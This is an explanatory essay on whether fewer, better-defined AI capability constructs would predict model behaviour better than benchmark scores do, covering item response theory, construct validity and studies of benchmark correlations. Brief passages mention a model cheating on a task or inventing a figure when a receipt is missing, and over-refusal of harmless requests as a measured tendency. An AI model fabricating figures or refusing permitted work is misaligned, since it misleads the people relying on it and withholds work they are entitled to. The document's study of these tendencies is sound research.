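# Taxonomies of AI capabilities: would fewer, better-defined constructs predict model behaviour better?

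## What is a capability construct, and what could it predict?

A taxonomy of AI capabilities is an organised list of things that AI models can do, such as reasoning about quantities or understanding a text. It defines each capability and describes how the capabilities relate. Psychologists have drawn up similar lists of human abilities for more than a century. AI models are usually compared using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. There are hundreds of benchmarks, and their scores matter outside research. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by the systemic risk they pose.

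People who build taxonomies hope that a short list of well-defined capabilities will predict a model's future behaviour better than a long list of narrow test scores does.

### From a benchmark score to one tax return

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model from January 2025, scored 79.8% on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) uses this score to show how little we can learn from an average. We cannot predict from it which AIME problems the model will solve, even when one is plainly easy and another plainly hard. It is also a poor guide to performance on other mathematics benchmarks. It is likely to be even less useful to an accountant who wants to know whether the model will get a client's tax bill right, because a tax return has less in common with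 AIME than those benchmarks do.

An item is a single question or task, such as one AIME problem or one client's tax return. A benchmark is a set of items with a scoring rule. A construct is a property that people infer from behaviour because nobody can observe it directly, such as mathematical reasoning. A capability is a construct about what a model can do when it tries. A taxonomy is a set of related constructs, such as mathematical reasoning, knowledge of law and reading comprehension, with defined boundaries between them.

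Salaudeen and colleagues contrast a construct with a criterion, which is something an evaluator can measure directly. Accuracy on last year's returns is a criterion. The accountant could measure it by running the model on old returns whose correct totals the firm already has, without a theory of mathematical ability. Starting from the AIME score, the accountant has to make two inferences, from competition problems to mathematical reasoning and from mathematical reasoning to tax. Salaudeen and colleagues hold that the wider the gap between measurement and claim, the more evidence the claim needs. Success on olympiad problems is decent evidence that a model can do textbook linear algebra, but much weaker evidence of expert-level human reasoning.

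A benchmark average also depends on which questions the benchmark includes. Llama-3.1-405B, a model from Meta, correctly answered 62% of roughly 3,800 questions that mainly required knowledge of natural science. Zhou and colleagues calculate that repeating the 699 hardest of those questions 500 times would lower the average to below 40%. Their estimate of the model's ability, the difficulty level at which it succeeds half the time, would not change.

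### Inferring a capability from correlated scores

A table of test scores might have a row for each of fifty models and a column for each of a dozen tests. If models that do well on one test also tend to do well on another, the two columns correlate. A latent factor is a possible explanation for the correlation. It is one unobserved number for each model that raises or lowers the model's scores on several tests. A computer searches for the numbers, and for how strongly they affect scores on each test, that best reproduce the correlations in the table. The part of a score that the factor doesn't explain is either specific to that test or noise.

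A researcher names a factor, for example "reasoning" or "comprehension", by looking at which tests have large weights on it, and the name can be wrong. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that factors extracted from language models' scores are often proxies for model size, because larger models do better on most tests. Psychologists did not face this problem because human populations have no equivalent of a parameter count.

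Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct it is said to measure. Two of the standard checks on it use correlations, and Kearns illustrates them with two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath, and a hypothetical geography test. The first check is convergent validity. If both mathematics tests measure mathematical skill, a model that beats the average on one should usually beat it on the other. The second is discriminant validity, which requires the mathematics tests to correlate more with each other than with the geography test.

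Suppose the two mathematics tests correlate at 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. If each correlates with geography at only 0.4, there is a case for a separate mathematical capability. If each also correlates with geography at 0.8, all three tests may only be measuring a general ability to do well on tests.

Real data look more like the bad case. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found an average rank correlation of 0.79 across twelve benchmarks on a public leaderboard, with every pair positively correlated. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each claims to measure. Model rankings often agreed as closely between a knowledge benchmark and a reasoning benchmark as between two benchmarks in the same group. Knowledge and reasoning may still be separate things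 inside a model. Developers may improve both at once, and Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of general strength, which raises all scores together. Agreement can also come from the way a test is marked. In some of their comparisons, a shared answer format predicted agreement between benchmarks better than a shared concept did.

### Item response theory

A correlation between averages is little help to someone with a single tax return. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, works at the level of the item. Its common two-parameter form is

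P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is the item's discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of success changes as ability passes the difficulty. When θ equals b, the chance of success is one half.

For example, a model might have an ability of 1, on an arbitrary scale, and attempt two tax items. A salary-only return has difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, so the model's chance of success is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or 73%. A return with foreign income has difficulty 2 and discrimination 1.5, so the chance falls to 1/(1 + exp(1.5)), or 18%. A better model with an ability of 2 would have an 88% chance on the easy return and 50% on the hard one, so the hard return separates the two models more. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports that discrimination varied about tenfold within each of the eight benchmarks studied.

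Multiple-choice questions need an adjustment for lucky guesses. The three-parameter version in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) adds a floor, c, so the chance of a correct answer becomes c + (1 − c) times the formula above. With four options and a floor of 25%, the chance for the hard item rises from 18% to 39%, even though the model's tax-law ability is unchanged.

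*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains that the formula makes a strong assumption, which is that results on two items rise and fall together only because stronger respondents do better on both. Two returns that both involve depreciation violate this assumption, since a model that knows the depreciation schedule will tend to get both right whatever its general ability. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to replace the single θ with several abilities per model. These abilities amount to a small taxonomy, but nobody has yet defined them.

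A more basic obstacle for the accountant is that analysts normally estimate an item's difficulty from many models' answers to that item, and no models have answered questions about this client's return. Zhou and colleagues note that most item response methods therefore cannot predict success on new items. The difficulty has to be estimated in advance from a description of what the item requires. They propose rating every item on 18 scales of demand.

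### What there is to predict

"Prediction" covers several different jobs in this literature, and success at one is weak evidence of success at another.

The least ambitious target is a model's average score on another benchmark. Zhu hid economic benchmarks one at a time and predicted each from the remaining eleven, using 96 model configurations. Averages are relatively easy to predict because good and bad luck on single items partly cancels out. The accountant's question is about one new item, so there are no other items to offset the luck. Answering it calls for an assessor, a separate predictor that takes in an item's features and returns the probability that a given model will succeed on it.

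Performance in real work is even harder to predict, partly because a job combines many small tasks. *TaxCalcBench* (2025) gave models complete sets of taxpayer information and, on its strict measure, counted a return as correct only if every evaluated line was correct. The best model in July 2025 got under a third of the returns right. A model can score this low without being bad at arithmetic. Zhou and colleagues give the example of ten simple additions that earn a mark only if all ten are correct. This is harder than one addition but requires the same level of quantitative reasoning. If a model got each line of a 50-line return right 98% of the time, with independent errors, it would complete about 36% of returns without a mistake.

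Models have improved a good deal since then. The top score on *TaxEval*, a private set of tax questions from the evaluation company Vals AI, had reached 80.38% by September 2026, and the company has stopped running new models on it because scores have saturated. But answering tax questions is different work from completing a return, so another figure of 80% leaves the accountant with much the same problem.

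Other people want to know about the next model before it exists. Kearns describes scaling laws, which relate a model's error to its size and training. Kearns also describes a later method by Ruan and colleagues, which estimates capabilities from weaker models' scores and extrapolates to stronger models. An assessor trained on one model's record does not automatically transfer to a successor, and Zhou and colleagues train a separate assessor for each model.

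Other constructs, called propensities, describe what a model tends to do in given circumstances, such as cheating on a task. A model that can calculate a tax bill correctly may still invent a figure when a receipt is missing, however high its score for mathematical capability. In the supplement to the version of their paper that *Nature* published under the same title, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) remark that both extremes of a personality trait are generally bad, so a scale for a propensity may not run from worse to better. Refusal is an example, since Desai and colleagues found that models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at accepting harmless ones.

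### Two ways of marking a predictor

A predictor of single items can rank them in the wrong order, or give probabilities that are too high or too low. Researchers measure the ranking with AUROC, the chance that the predictor ranks a random success above a random failure. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Here are an imaginary assessor's forecasts for five returns. The model gets four of them right.

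| Return | Forecast chance of success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | right |
| B | 0.90 | right |
| C | 0.80 | right |
| D | 0.70 | wrong |
| E | 0.55 | right |

Each of the four successes can be paired with the one failure. The assessor ranks the success higher in three pairs (A, B and C against D) and lower in one (E against D), so its AUROC is 0.75.

If the benchmark average replaces the assessor, every return gets a forecast of 0.80. All four pairs are then ties, and each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 0.5. It would also be 0.5 with five thousand returns, because a constant forecast cannot rank them.

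Calibration error is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed success rates, computed over groups of similar forecasts. Suppose an assessor gives ten items a 90% chance of success and the model gets seven right, a gap of 20 points. The assessor gives ten more items a 60% chance and the model gets six right, a gap of zero. The calibration error is 10 points, or 0.10. The constant forecast of 0.80 has zero calibration error on the five returns above, because the model got 80% of them right. If the model gets only 30% right on a new batch of unfamiliar work, the same forecast is off by 50 points, and its AUROC is still 0.5.

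*PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for assessors, recommends AUROC for comparing assessors across models of different accuracy, because the values for perfect and random prediction don't change with the model's accuracy. It also reports Winkler's score, which is zero for any predictor that always predicts the model's average accuracy.

A high AUROC over items pooled from several benchmarks may come in large part from distinguishing easy benchmarks from hard ones. For example, suppose a model averages 90% on ten items from an easy benchmark and 30% on ten from a hard one. If the forecast for each item is its own benchmark's average, the AUROC over all twenty items is 0.81, although the forecasts contain no information about which items within either benchmark the model will get right.

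### Fewer, and better defined

The idea that fewer, better-defined constructs would predict better contains two claims, and either could be true without the other.

The statistical argument for fewer constructs is that each estimate draws on more items and is therefore less noisy. But a broad construct can hide a specific weakness. If "mathematics" includes applying tax rules, a model that is excellent at algebra but handles tax deductions badly can still score high enough to seem safe for accounting work.

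The claim that better definitions improve prediction is about new items. If two people reading the definition of quantitative reasoning would agree on how much of it a tax return requires, they can compare that requirement with the model's level before the model tries the return. Better definitions may make the list of constructs longer, for instance by splitting "mathematics" into arithmetic, knowledge of tax law and the handling of long instructions. A latent factor is only a column of numbers until somebody names it, so a statistician can also shorten the list without defining anything.

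Desai and colleagues tested something close to the claim that fewer constructs predict better, by comparing how well one shared ability and two separate abilities predicted models' answers on a pair of benchmarks. For pairs of one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark, separate abilities raised the AUROC by only 0.011 on average. For refusal paired with over-refusal, the gain was 0.062. Merging two constructs therefore reduced predictive performance by almost nothing in the first case and noticeably more in the second, although the definitions were unchanged in both. In Zhu's results, a single factor dominated the twelve benchmarks, yet three factors predicted the held-out economic scores slightly better than one did under the linear methods that fitted best. Under methods that use decision trees, one factor predicted them better than three.

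Testing whether better definitions improve prediction requires a different experiment. The researcher must keep the number of constructs fixed, change only the wording that raters use to judge what an item demands, and compare AUROC and calibration error on items not used to build the predictor.

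## How well defined are the capabilities that benchmarks claim to measure?

To test whether a better definition of quantitative reasoning improves prediction, researchers need an existing definition to compare it with, but many benchmarks don't supply one. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks, and its figures imply that only about two in five came with a widely agreed definition of what they measure.

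### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, narrowed them to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then kept the 445 papers that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

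For each benchmark, a reviewer recorded the phenomenon (the review's term for a construct), the task, the metric and the claims its authors made from the results. For GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer.

Of the papers reviewed, 78.2% defined the phenomenon their benchmark was meant to measure. Reviewers judged 52.2% of those definitions to be widely agreed and 47.8% to be contested, so about 41% of all the papers had a widely agreed definition. Alignment benchmarks often had contested definitions because researchers disagree about what "harmlessness" means.

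A contested definition can still be precise. Researchers disagree about what reasoning is, but benchmark developers can state what they mean by it and what they exclude, such as repeating a memorised answer. Raters can then agree on how much reasoning an item requires without agreeing that the definition is the best one. The review's "contested" group includes both phenomena with several competing definitions and phenomena with no clear definition, so the 41% figure does not show what share of the definitions could be used to predict model behaviour.

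The reviewers' own categories were also somewhat imprecise. Two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, and their average agreement was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a yes/no question, that would mean they agreed about 76% of the time. The broad pattern is probably reliable, but small differences between percentages mean little.

Reviewers classed 61.2% of the phenomena as composites of several abilities and 36.5% as single abilities, such as finding a route across a two-dimensional map. One benchmark's composite, "agentic capabilities", required a model to recognise what the user wanted, stay aligned with it and produce output in a set structure. A model that misunderstands its users and one that misplaces commas could get the same low score, although they would fail at different jobs.

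A missing definition also makes it hard to choose items. To draw a random sample of tax problems, a researcher first has to decide what counts as a tax problem. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used any random sampling. Some targeted sampling, in which researchers map out a space of tasks and deliberately pick items from it, was used in 55.2%. About 39% relied at least partly on data that was easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from AIME, an exam students sit without a calculator. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on the benchmark would not predict how the model handles larger numbers.

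Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models. A score of 70% on 200 questions has a standard error of about three percentage points, so a two-point lead over another model may be due to chance. About half of the papers (53.4%) offered evidence that the benchmark measured what its authors said it did.

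Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, including that benchmark developers define a capability precisely enough to turn into tasks, state what the definition leaves out, and measure each component separately. Developers should also check whether unrelated demands affect the score, since 21.1% of the benchmarks required a particular output format, which can be hard for a model to produce. GSM8K does fairly well by these standards, but its creators attributed its difficulty to a combination of reading comprehension and logical reasoning. Bean and colleagues suggest rating each problem by how much of each skill it requires, as Zhou and colleagues do with their scales.

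The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and it stops at 2024. More recent work on coding agents, which write and run software with little supervision, suggests that the habit has persisted. For *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (2026), one author read the paper that introduced each benchmark to identify the construct it claimed to measure. Some papers never stated one, so the author inferred it from how they presented their tasks. The resulting list includes "coding capability", "software engineering capability" and "bug fixing capability", all scored by the share of tasks that a model passes. A reader can't tell from the labels alone whether these are three abilities or one.

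### The jingle and jangle fallacies

Psychologists have long had names for two mistakes about what tests measure. The jingle fallacy is assuming that two tests measure the same thing because they have the same name, and the jangle fallacy is assuming that they measure different things because their names differ. Hanfstingl, Oberleiter and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting jingle and jangle fallacies by identifying consistencies and variabilities*, trace "jingle" to Edward Thorndike in 1904 and "jangle" to Truman Kelley in 1927. Kelley's example was "intelligence" and "achievement".

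In *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle*, Wulff and Mata (2025) use personality questionnaires to illustrate how measures with the same name can differ and measures with different names can overlap. Two measures are both called "orderliness", but one includes the statement "I do unexpected things" and the other "I can never find anything", and a spontaneous person may also be very tidy. "Grit" and "conscientiousness" sound different, but questionnaires for both ask people whether they finish whatever they begin. The American Psychological Association's database of tests now has more than 38,000 constructs, and according to *Psychological measures aren't toothbrushes*, it includes 15 different tests called "job satisfaction scale".

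Bias is probably a case of jingle in AI, where one name is used for different constructs. BBQ, a benchmark for social stereotypes, uses questions about people in ambiguous situations. In one item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to say who is strong. The correct response is that the question can't be answered. In DecodingTrust-Fair, another bias benchmark, the model reads a person's attributes, such as race, gender, age and education, and predicts whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year. The score depends on how far the predictions differ between groups.

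If "gender bias" were one property, models should rank similarly on different tests of it. Desai and colleagues found that rankings were more similar between different parts of the same benchmark, such as BBQ's questions on gender and on race, than between two benchmarks' questions on gender. Correlations between benchmarks for refusing harmful requests, and between benchmarks for detecting unsafe content, were also often near or below zero.

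Test format can also lower the correlation between benchmarks, so a low correlation does not prove a jingle, in which one name covers different constructs. Desai and colleagues found that rankings on a multiple-choice version of SGBench, a refusal benchmark, resembled rankings on other multiple-choice tests more than rankings on refusal tests with free responses. Bias may also have several legitimate parts that need not correlate, and Desai and colleagues do not treat weak agreement as evidence of a badly built benchmark.

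Knowledge and reasoning are the most likely case of jangle, where two names refer to the same ability, since modelling them as separate abilities barely improved Desai and colleagues' predictions. Modelling two reasoning benchmarks as separate abilities improved AUROC slightly more, by 0.016. By this measure, a reasoning benchmark has no more in common with another reasoning benchmark than with a test of knowledge.

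Merging knowledge and reasoning scores on that basis would be premature, because they might still predict different things outside the tests. *Extending Lawson and Robins' (2021) guideline* (Blötner, 2025) recommends that psychologists state in advance which outside criteria two constructs should correlate with equally and which they should correlate with differently, and then check. An AI researcher could do the same with knowledge and reasoning scores, using completed tax returns and success at debugging software as criteria. If the two scores predicted both outcomes equally well, a single name would be enough for those purposes.

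Over-refusal, the tendency to turn down harmless requests, shows that a new construct can be justified. A model that refuses everything would get full marks on a test of refusing harmful requests, so researchers built separate tests to catch excessive caution. Desai and colleagues checked whether one of these, OR-Bench, would fit better under reasoning, knowledge or comprehension, and found that it fitted much worse under all three. The designers had explained how their construct differed from the most similar existing one, and the scores supported the distinction.

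Correcting a jangle (two names for one construct) makes a taxonomy shorter, and correcting a jingle (one name for two constructs) makes it longer. *Beyond redundancy* argues that psychologists pay more attention to jangle, partly because factor analysis and similar tools make redundancy relatively easy to detect, and that they can therefore mistake real distinctions for redundant ones. Wulff and Mata describe a set of personality measures with 75% fewer constructs, produced by using language models to compare the meanings of labels and questions. They add that constructs with similar meanings can still differ, as feeling stressed differs from having high levels of a stress hormone. Shortening a list of AI capabilities by merging whatever correlates would also risk losing real distinctions.

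### What BBQ and WMDP scores depend on

A single benchmark can measure several constructs, or a different construct from the one it describes. In September 2026, the American research institute Ai2 released *BenchMIRT*, a method for finding out which abilities each question depends on. Ai2 applied it to results from 100 models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six for general reasoning and ten for safety.

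The method is a form of item response theory that gives each model several abilities. In a standard version with two abilities, the term a(θ − b) in the earlier formula becomes a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's abilities, a₁ and a₂ are the question's weights on them, and d sets the question's difficulty. The program found two dominant dimensions, which Ai2 identified as safety and general reasoning, even though Ai2 had not specified which benchmarks were about safety. Ai2 found the same two dimensions when it repeated the analysis from scratch.

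BBQ belongs to Ai2's safety suite, but its scores correlated much more strongly with reasoning than with safety. One of its questions is about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber. The model has to keep track of who is who and answer from the evidence in the passage. If it wrongly picks the grandfather, the cause may be a stereotype about old people and technology or a failure to follow the passage.

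Suppose, for example, that a question has a weight of 0.2 on safety, a weight of 1.5 on reasoning and a difficulty of 0. A safe but weak model, with a safety level of 2 and a reasoning level of −1, has a 25% chance of answering correctly. A less safe but stronger model, with a safety level of −1 and a reasoning level of 2, has a 94% chance. A test made up of such questions would rank the less safe model first.

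Desai and colleagues reached the same conclusion about BBQ using a different method. Rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks, by 0.15. They also note that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model.

The WMDP benchmark tests dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security, such as how to exploit a computer system. A model can score well by refusing to provide that knowledge or by lacking it. Models that reasoned better scored lower, presumably because they knew more of the answers. A high score therefore doesn't show whether a model is cautious or ignorant, which matters because an ignorant model might become dangerous if someone connected it to a search engine, while a cautious one might still refuse.

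These results fit the wider criticism reviewed in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), which was written for the European Commission's research centre and covers about 100 critical publications. The review lists construct validity among the recurring problems and reports evidence that scores on safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability. A developer could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, which critics call "safetywashing".

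Ai2 also found differences within benchmarks. HarmBench tests whether models comply with harmful requests. Its questions about phishing emails and malware aligned with safety much more than its copyright questions, such as a request for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World". WildJailbreak combines harmful prompts with harmless ones that an overcautious model might refuse. The harmful prompts were more closely associated with safety and the harmless ones with reasoning, so the average of the two is hard to interpret. Reporting a separate score for each would be an easy improvement.

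Ai2 analysed reasoning and safety benchmarks and found a reasoning dimension and a safety dimension. The result is stable when the analysis is repeated on the same data, but a different set of benchmarks might produce different dimensions, so their number should not be taken as a count of what models can do. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often differs from data from human tests. BenchMIRT had about 340 times as many questions as models, whereas a large school exam has far more candidates than questions.

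### Can any benchmark measure a general ability?

"General reasoning" is a broad name for what six benchmarks have in common. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) made an early case against names like this. Its title comes from a *Sesame Street* book in which Grover visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the world, but has a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

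Raji and colleagues argue that no finite dataset can represent a general ability such as "visual understanding" or "language understanding". Their main examples are ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of English-language tasks. In ImageNet's 2011 version, 45% of the images came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. GLUE's creators collected 30 proposals through an informal survey of colleagues and filtered them largely on practical grounds, such as licensing and whether models still had room to improve. The final eight or nine tasks did not cover the skills of language understanding systematically and barely tested how models handle negation. They also mixed knowledge of English, which is fairly self-contained, with knowledge of the world, which has no obvious limit.

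A finite set of tasks can measure a broad capability if it is sampled from a known population. A pollster can estimate how millions of people will vote by asking a thousand of them, because the pollster knows who is eligible and can sample from that group. Nobody has drawn up an equivalent list of tasks for language understanding, so it is unclear what GLUE's tasks are a sample of. The objection is much weaker for a bounded construct, such as solving grade-school word problems with basic arithmetic. Raji and colleagues want benchmarks for concrete, well-scoped tasks and do not think a bigger general benchmark would solve the problem.

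### Ranking models without naming an ability

Benchmarks have still been very useful. ImageNet's categories were a strange mixture of dog breeds and beaches, but a neural network's success on it in 2012 set off the deep learning boom. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist and the author of a new book on benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Hardt believes benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be fixed.

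Hardt argues that benchmarks have succeeded partly because they rank models reliably. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) summarises this argument and the evidence for it. When researchers rebuilt the test sets of ImageNet and of CIFAR-10, another image benchmark, models' accuracy changed but their ranking stayed the same. Later studies found similarly stable rankings under many other changes to the data. Researchers can produce these rankings without defining "visual understanding".

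This is a good defence of using benchmarks to choose between models, since an accountant choosing between two models only needs to know which is better. But to decide whether to check a tax return by hand, the accountant needs to know how likely it is to be wrong, and the models' accuracy did not carry over to the rebuilt tests.

Even rankings are less reliable for language models. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* notes that rankings are stable only when all the models have trained on the same data, and competing companies train on different data. The strong correlations Zhu found between benchmarks suggest that rankings stay largely consistent anyway, but details of the test can change them. Desai and colleagues compared their rankings with those from HELM, an earlier large study, on benchmarks both had used. The average correlation was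 0.74 on ten benchmarks but only 0.25 on four others, where free-response answers had to match a label exactly and the two studies had prompted the models differently. Only three models appeared in both studies, so these figures are rough.

The usefulness of a ranking also depends on what the benchmark measures. A company that wants the least biased model and picks the one with the highest accuracy on the BBQ bias benchmark may instead get the one that reasons best. Getting the same ranking on a repeat test would not reveal the mistake.

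## What makes a definition of a capability good enough to predict from?

If quantitative reasoning is defined only as "the ability to reason with numbers", an accountant can't judge how much of it a tax return requires. A more useful definition would refer to the number of steps, the size of the figures and how much of the method the model must work out for itself, although it could still be wrong about what makes a return hard.

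Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about how test scores relate to attributes that nobody can observe. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three of their answers (the nomological, inferential and causal accounts of construct validity) and asks which researchers should adopt for language models. All three are mainly about what scores mean, but each also affects what a definition should contain and what people can predict from it.

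### The nomological account

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, held that explaining what something is means stating the laws in which it occurs. They called a connected system of such laws a nomological network. A law can connect a construct such as reasoning to another construct, such as memory, or to something observable, such as exam marks. It can be a statistical tendency rather than a strict rule. Some of the laws must involve observations, because otherwise no evidence could count against the network.

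In one of their examples, a test score correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Scores also correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the students are and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. This pattern fits anxiety much better than ambition.

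A nomological definition therefore has to state what the construct should and shouldn't correlate with. It can then support predictions about situations that nobody has studied. A counsellor who has to predict how a client will behave in a unique situation can use what psychologists know about anxiety in general. Similarly, a nomological definition of quantitative reasoning might link it to success at budgets, loan calculations and tax returns. An evaluator who had confirmed the links to budgets and loans would have some reason to trust the link to tax returns.

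Cronbach and Meehl also describe how a definition can lead to wrong predictions. A researcher gives people seven tests and finds that four of them (vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and spotting similarities) share a large common factor, which the researcher names "manipulation of words". The name seems right at first, since people with low scores also struggle to express their ideas and misread complex directions. Then a test of arranging blocks, with instructions in mime, turns out to depend heavily on the same factor. The definition was clear and fitted all the earlier results, and only a new kind of task exposed the mistake.

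### The inferential account

The psychologist Samuel Messick argued in 1989 that validity concerns the conclusions people draw from a score and the actions they take because of it. On this view, a mathematics benchmark is valid only for particular conclusions or uses. It may support the conclusion that a model can help with homework, but not that the model can file a tax return.

Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, gives a procedure for checking whether a test score supports a decision. Test users write out every step from the score to the decision, including the assumptions, and then collect evidence on the most doubtful steps. Kane's example is a college that uses an algebra test to place students in calculus or remedial algebra. The college assumes that calculus requires algebra, that the test measures the right algebra reliably, and that the pass mark separates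 students who know enough from those who don't. It also assumes that the remedial course works, and that students who pass the test would gain little from taking it. If the remedial course taught nothing, even a perfect algebra test would be no use for placement.

Most such arguments involve both generalisation and extrapolation. The college generalises when it assumes that a student's score would be similar on another day or with another marker. It extrapolates when it assumes that students who can answer multiple-choice questions can also use algebra in a calculus problem. An accountant generalises from a sample of benchmark questions to similar questions, then extrapolates to a client's tax return. The extrapolation is usually more doubtful than the generalisation.

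An inferential definition must state which conclusions a score is meant to support and the assumptions behind them. It permits a prediction only if someone has checked the steps that lead to it. This suits an accountant with one decision to make, but it helps little if a researcher hasn't yet decided what "reasoning" is.

### The causal account

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) proposed that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. They wanted researchers to study how the attribute affects the scores instead of how it correlates with other attributes.

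Correlation is not enough to show what a test measures, because two different things can rise and fall together. Borsboom's dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, gives the example of thunder and lightning. The loudness of the thunder and the intensity of the lightning may correlate perfectly, since both depend on how strong the discharge is and how far away. Someone could use a sound meter to predict the intensity of the lightning, but the meter would still be measuring sound. Similarly, height and weight correlate at about 0.80, but bathroom scales measure weight, not height.

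The example shows that people can predict well without measuring the right thing. But someone who understands the causes also knows when the prediction will fail. In a soundproofed room, the meter will show less thunder even though the lightning is just as bright. Similarly, a mathematics benchmark might predict success at tax returns only because developers who train their models on more mathematics also train them on more accounting. If one developer added only mathematics, its model's benchmark score would rise, but the model might not get better at tax returns.

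A causal definition has to identify a real property of the model and explain how that property affects the answers. Such a definition would let an evaluator predict what happens when somebody changes the model or the test, which a table of correlations can't do.

### Which account suits language models?

Freiesleben recommends the nomological account. The causal account requires evidence that something like reasoning exists inside a language model, and there is little such evidence. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who look for the internal parts that produce a model's behaviour, have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things such as addition or the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge. The inferential account avoids this problem but leaves the construct underdeveloped, and Freiesleben notes that even Kane thinks theoretical constructs usually need a network.

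Borsboom argued that networks in psychology are too loose to identify anything. If intelligence is whatever correlates positively with general knowledge and negatively with criminal behaviour, many other things also fit the description, perhaps including years of schooling. Freiesleben replies that psychologists have sparse networks because it is hard to test the same people on many constructs, whereas researchers can give a language model as many tests as they like.

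This reply is only partly convincing. More tests help to separate two constructs only if some of the tests correlate more strongly with one construct than with the other. The benchmarks in Zhu's study correlated so strongly with each other that a hundred more might all correlate about equally with reasoning and knowledge.

Freiesleben suggests starting with a network from human psychology, the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, in which reasoning is one of several broad abilities and should rise with working memory. Some studies have reported language models with very strong reasoning and very weak working memory. Either the tests are poor or the human theory doesn't fit language models, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first. This is sensible because many benchmarks lack a clear definition, but a researcher who always blamed the benchmark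 would never discover that the theory was wrong. Cronbach and Meehl set a limit on this, because they thought nobody could keep claiming to measure a construct despite repeated negative results.

The recommendation is also open to dispute among psychologists. *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* calls for a move from nomological networks to "pragmatic theories". Freiesleben mentions a more conciliatory proposal that the three accounts complement one another, which is supported by Kane and by Hood's *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism* (2009). This seems right for prediction. The accountant needs a network to find out which constructs matter for tax, an argument linking the score to this return, and some idea of the causes to notice when the usual pattern will break.

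### Capabilities as dispositions

Evaluators can study causes without locating reasoning inside a model. *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) defines a capability as a disposition, a stable property defined by what would happen under certain conditions. A wine glass, for example, is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. An engineer measures its fragility by finding out how much force breaks it, and doesn't need to know why glass breaks. Similarly, an evaluator measures a capability by finding out how a model's chance of success changes as tasks become more demanding.

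They write this relation as

p(v | π, θ)

where v is the behaviour, such as a correct answer, π stands for the features of the task that affect it, and θ for the properties of the model. The evaluator keeps the model fixed, varies π and records how often the model succeeds. For arithmetic, Voudouris and colleagues suggest varying the number of steps, the number of digits and the complexity of the carrying. Anyone can work these out before a model sees the problem. (A propensity has the same form, but π then describes incentives instead of demands.)

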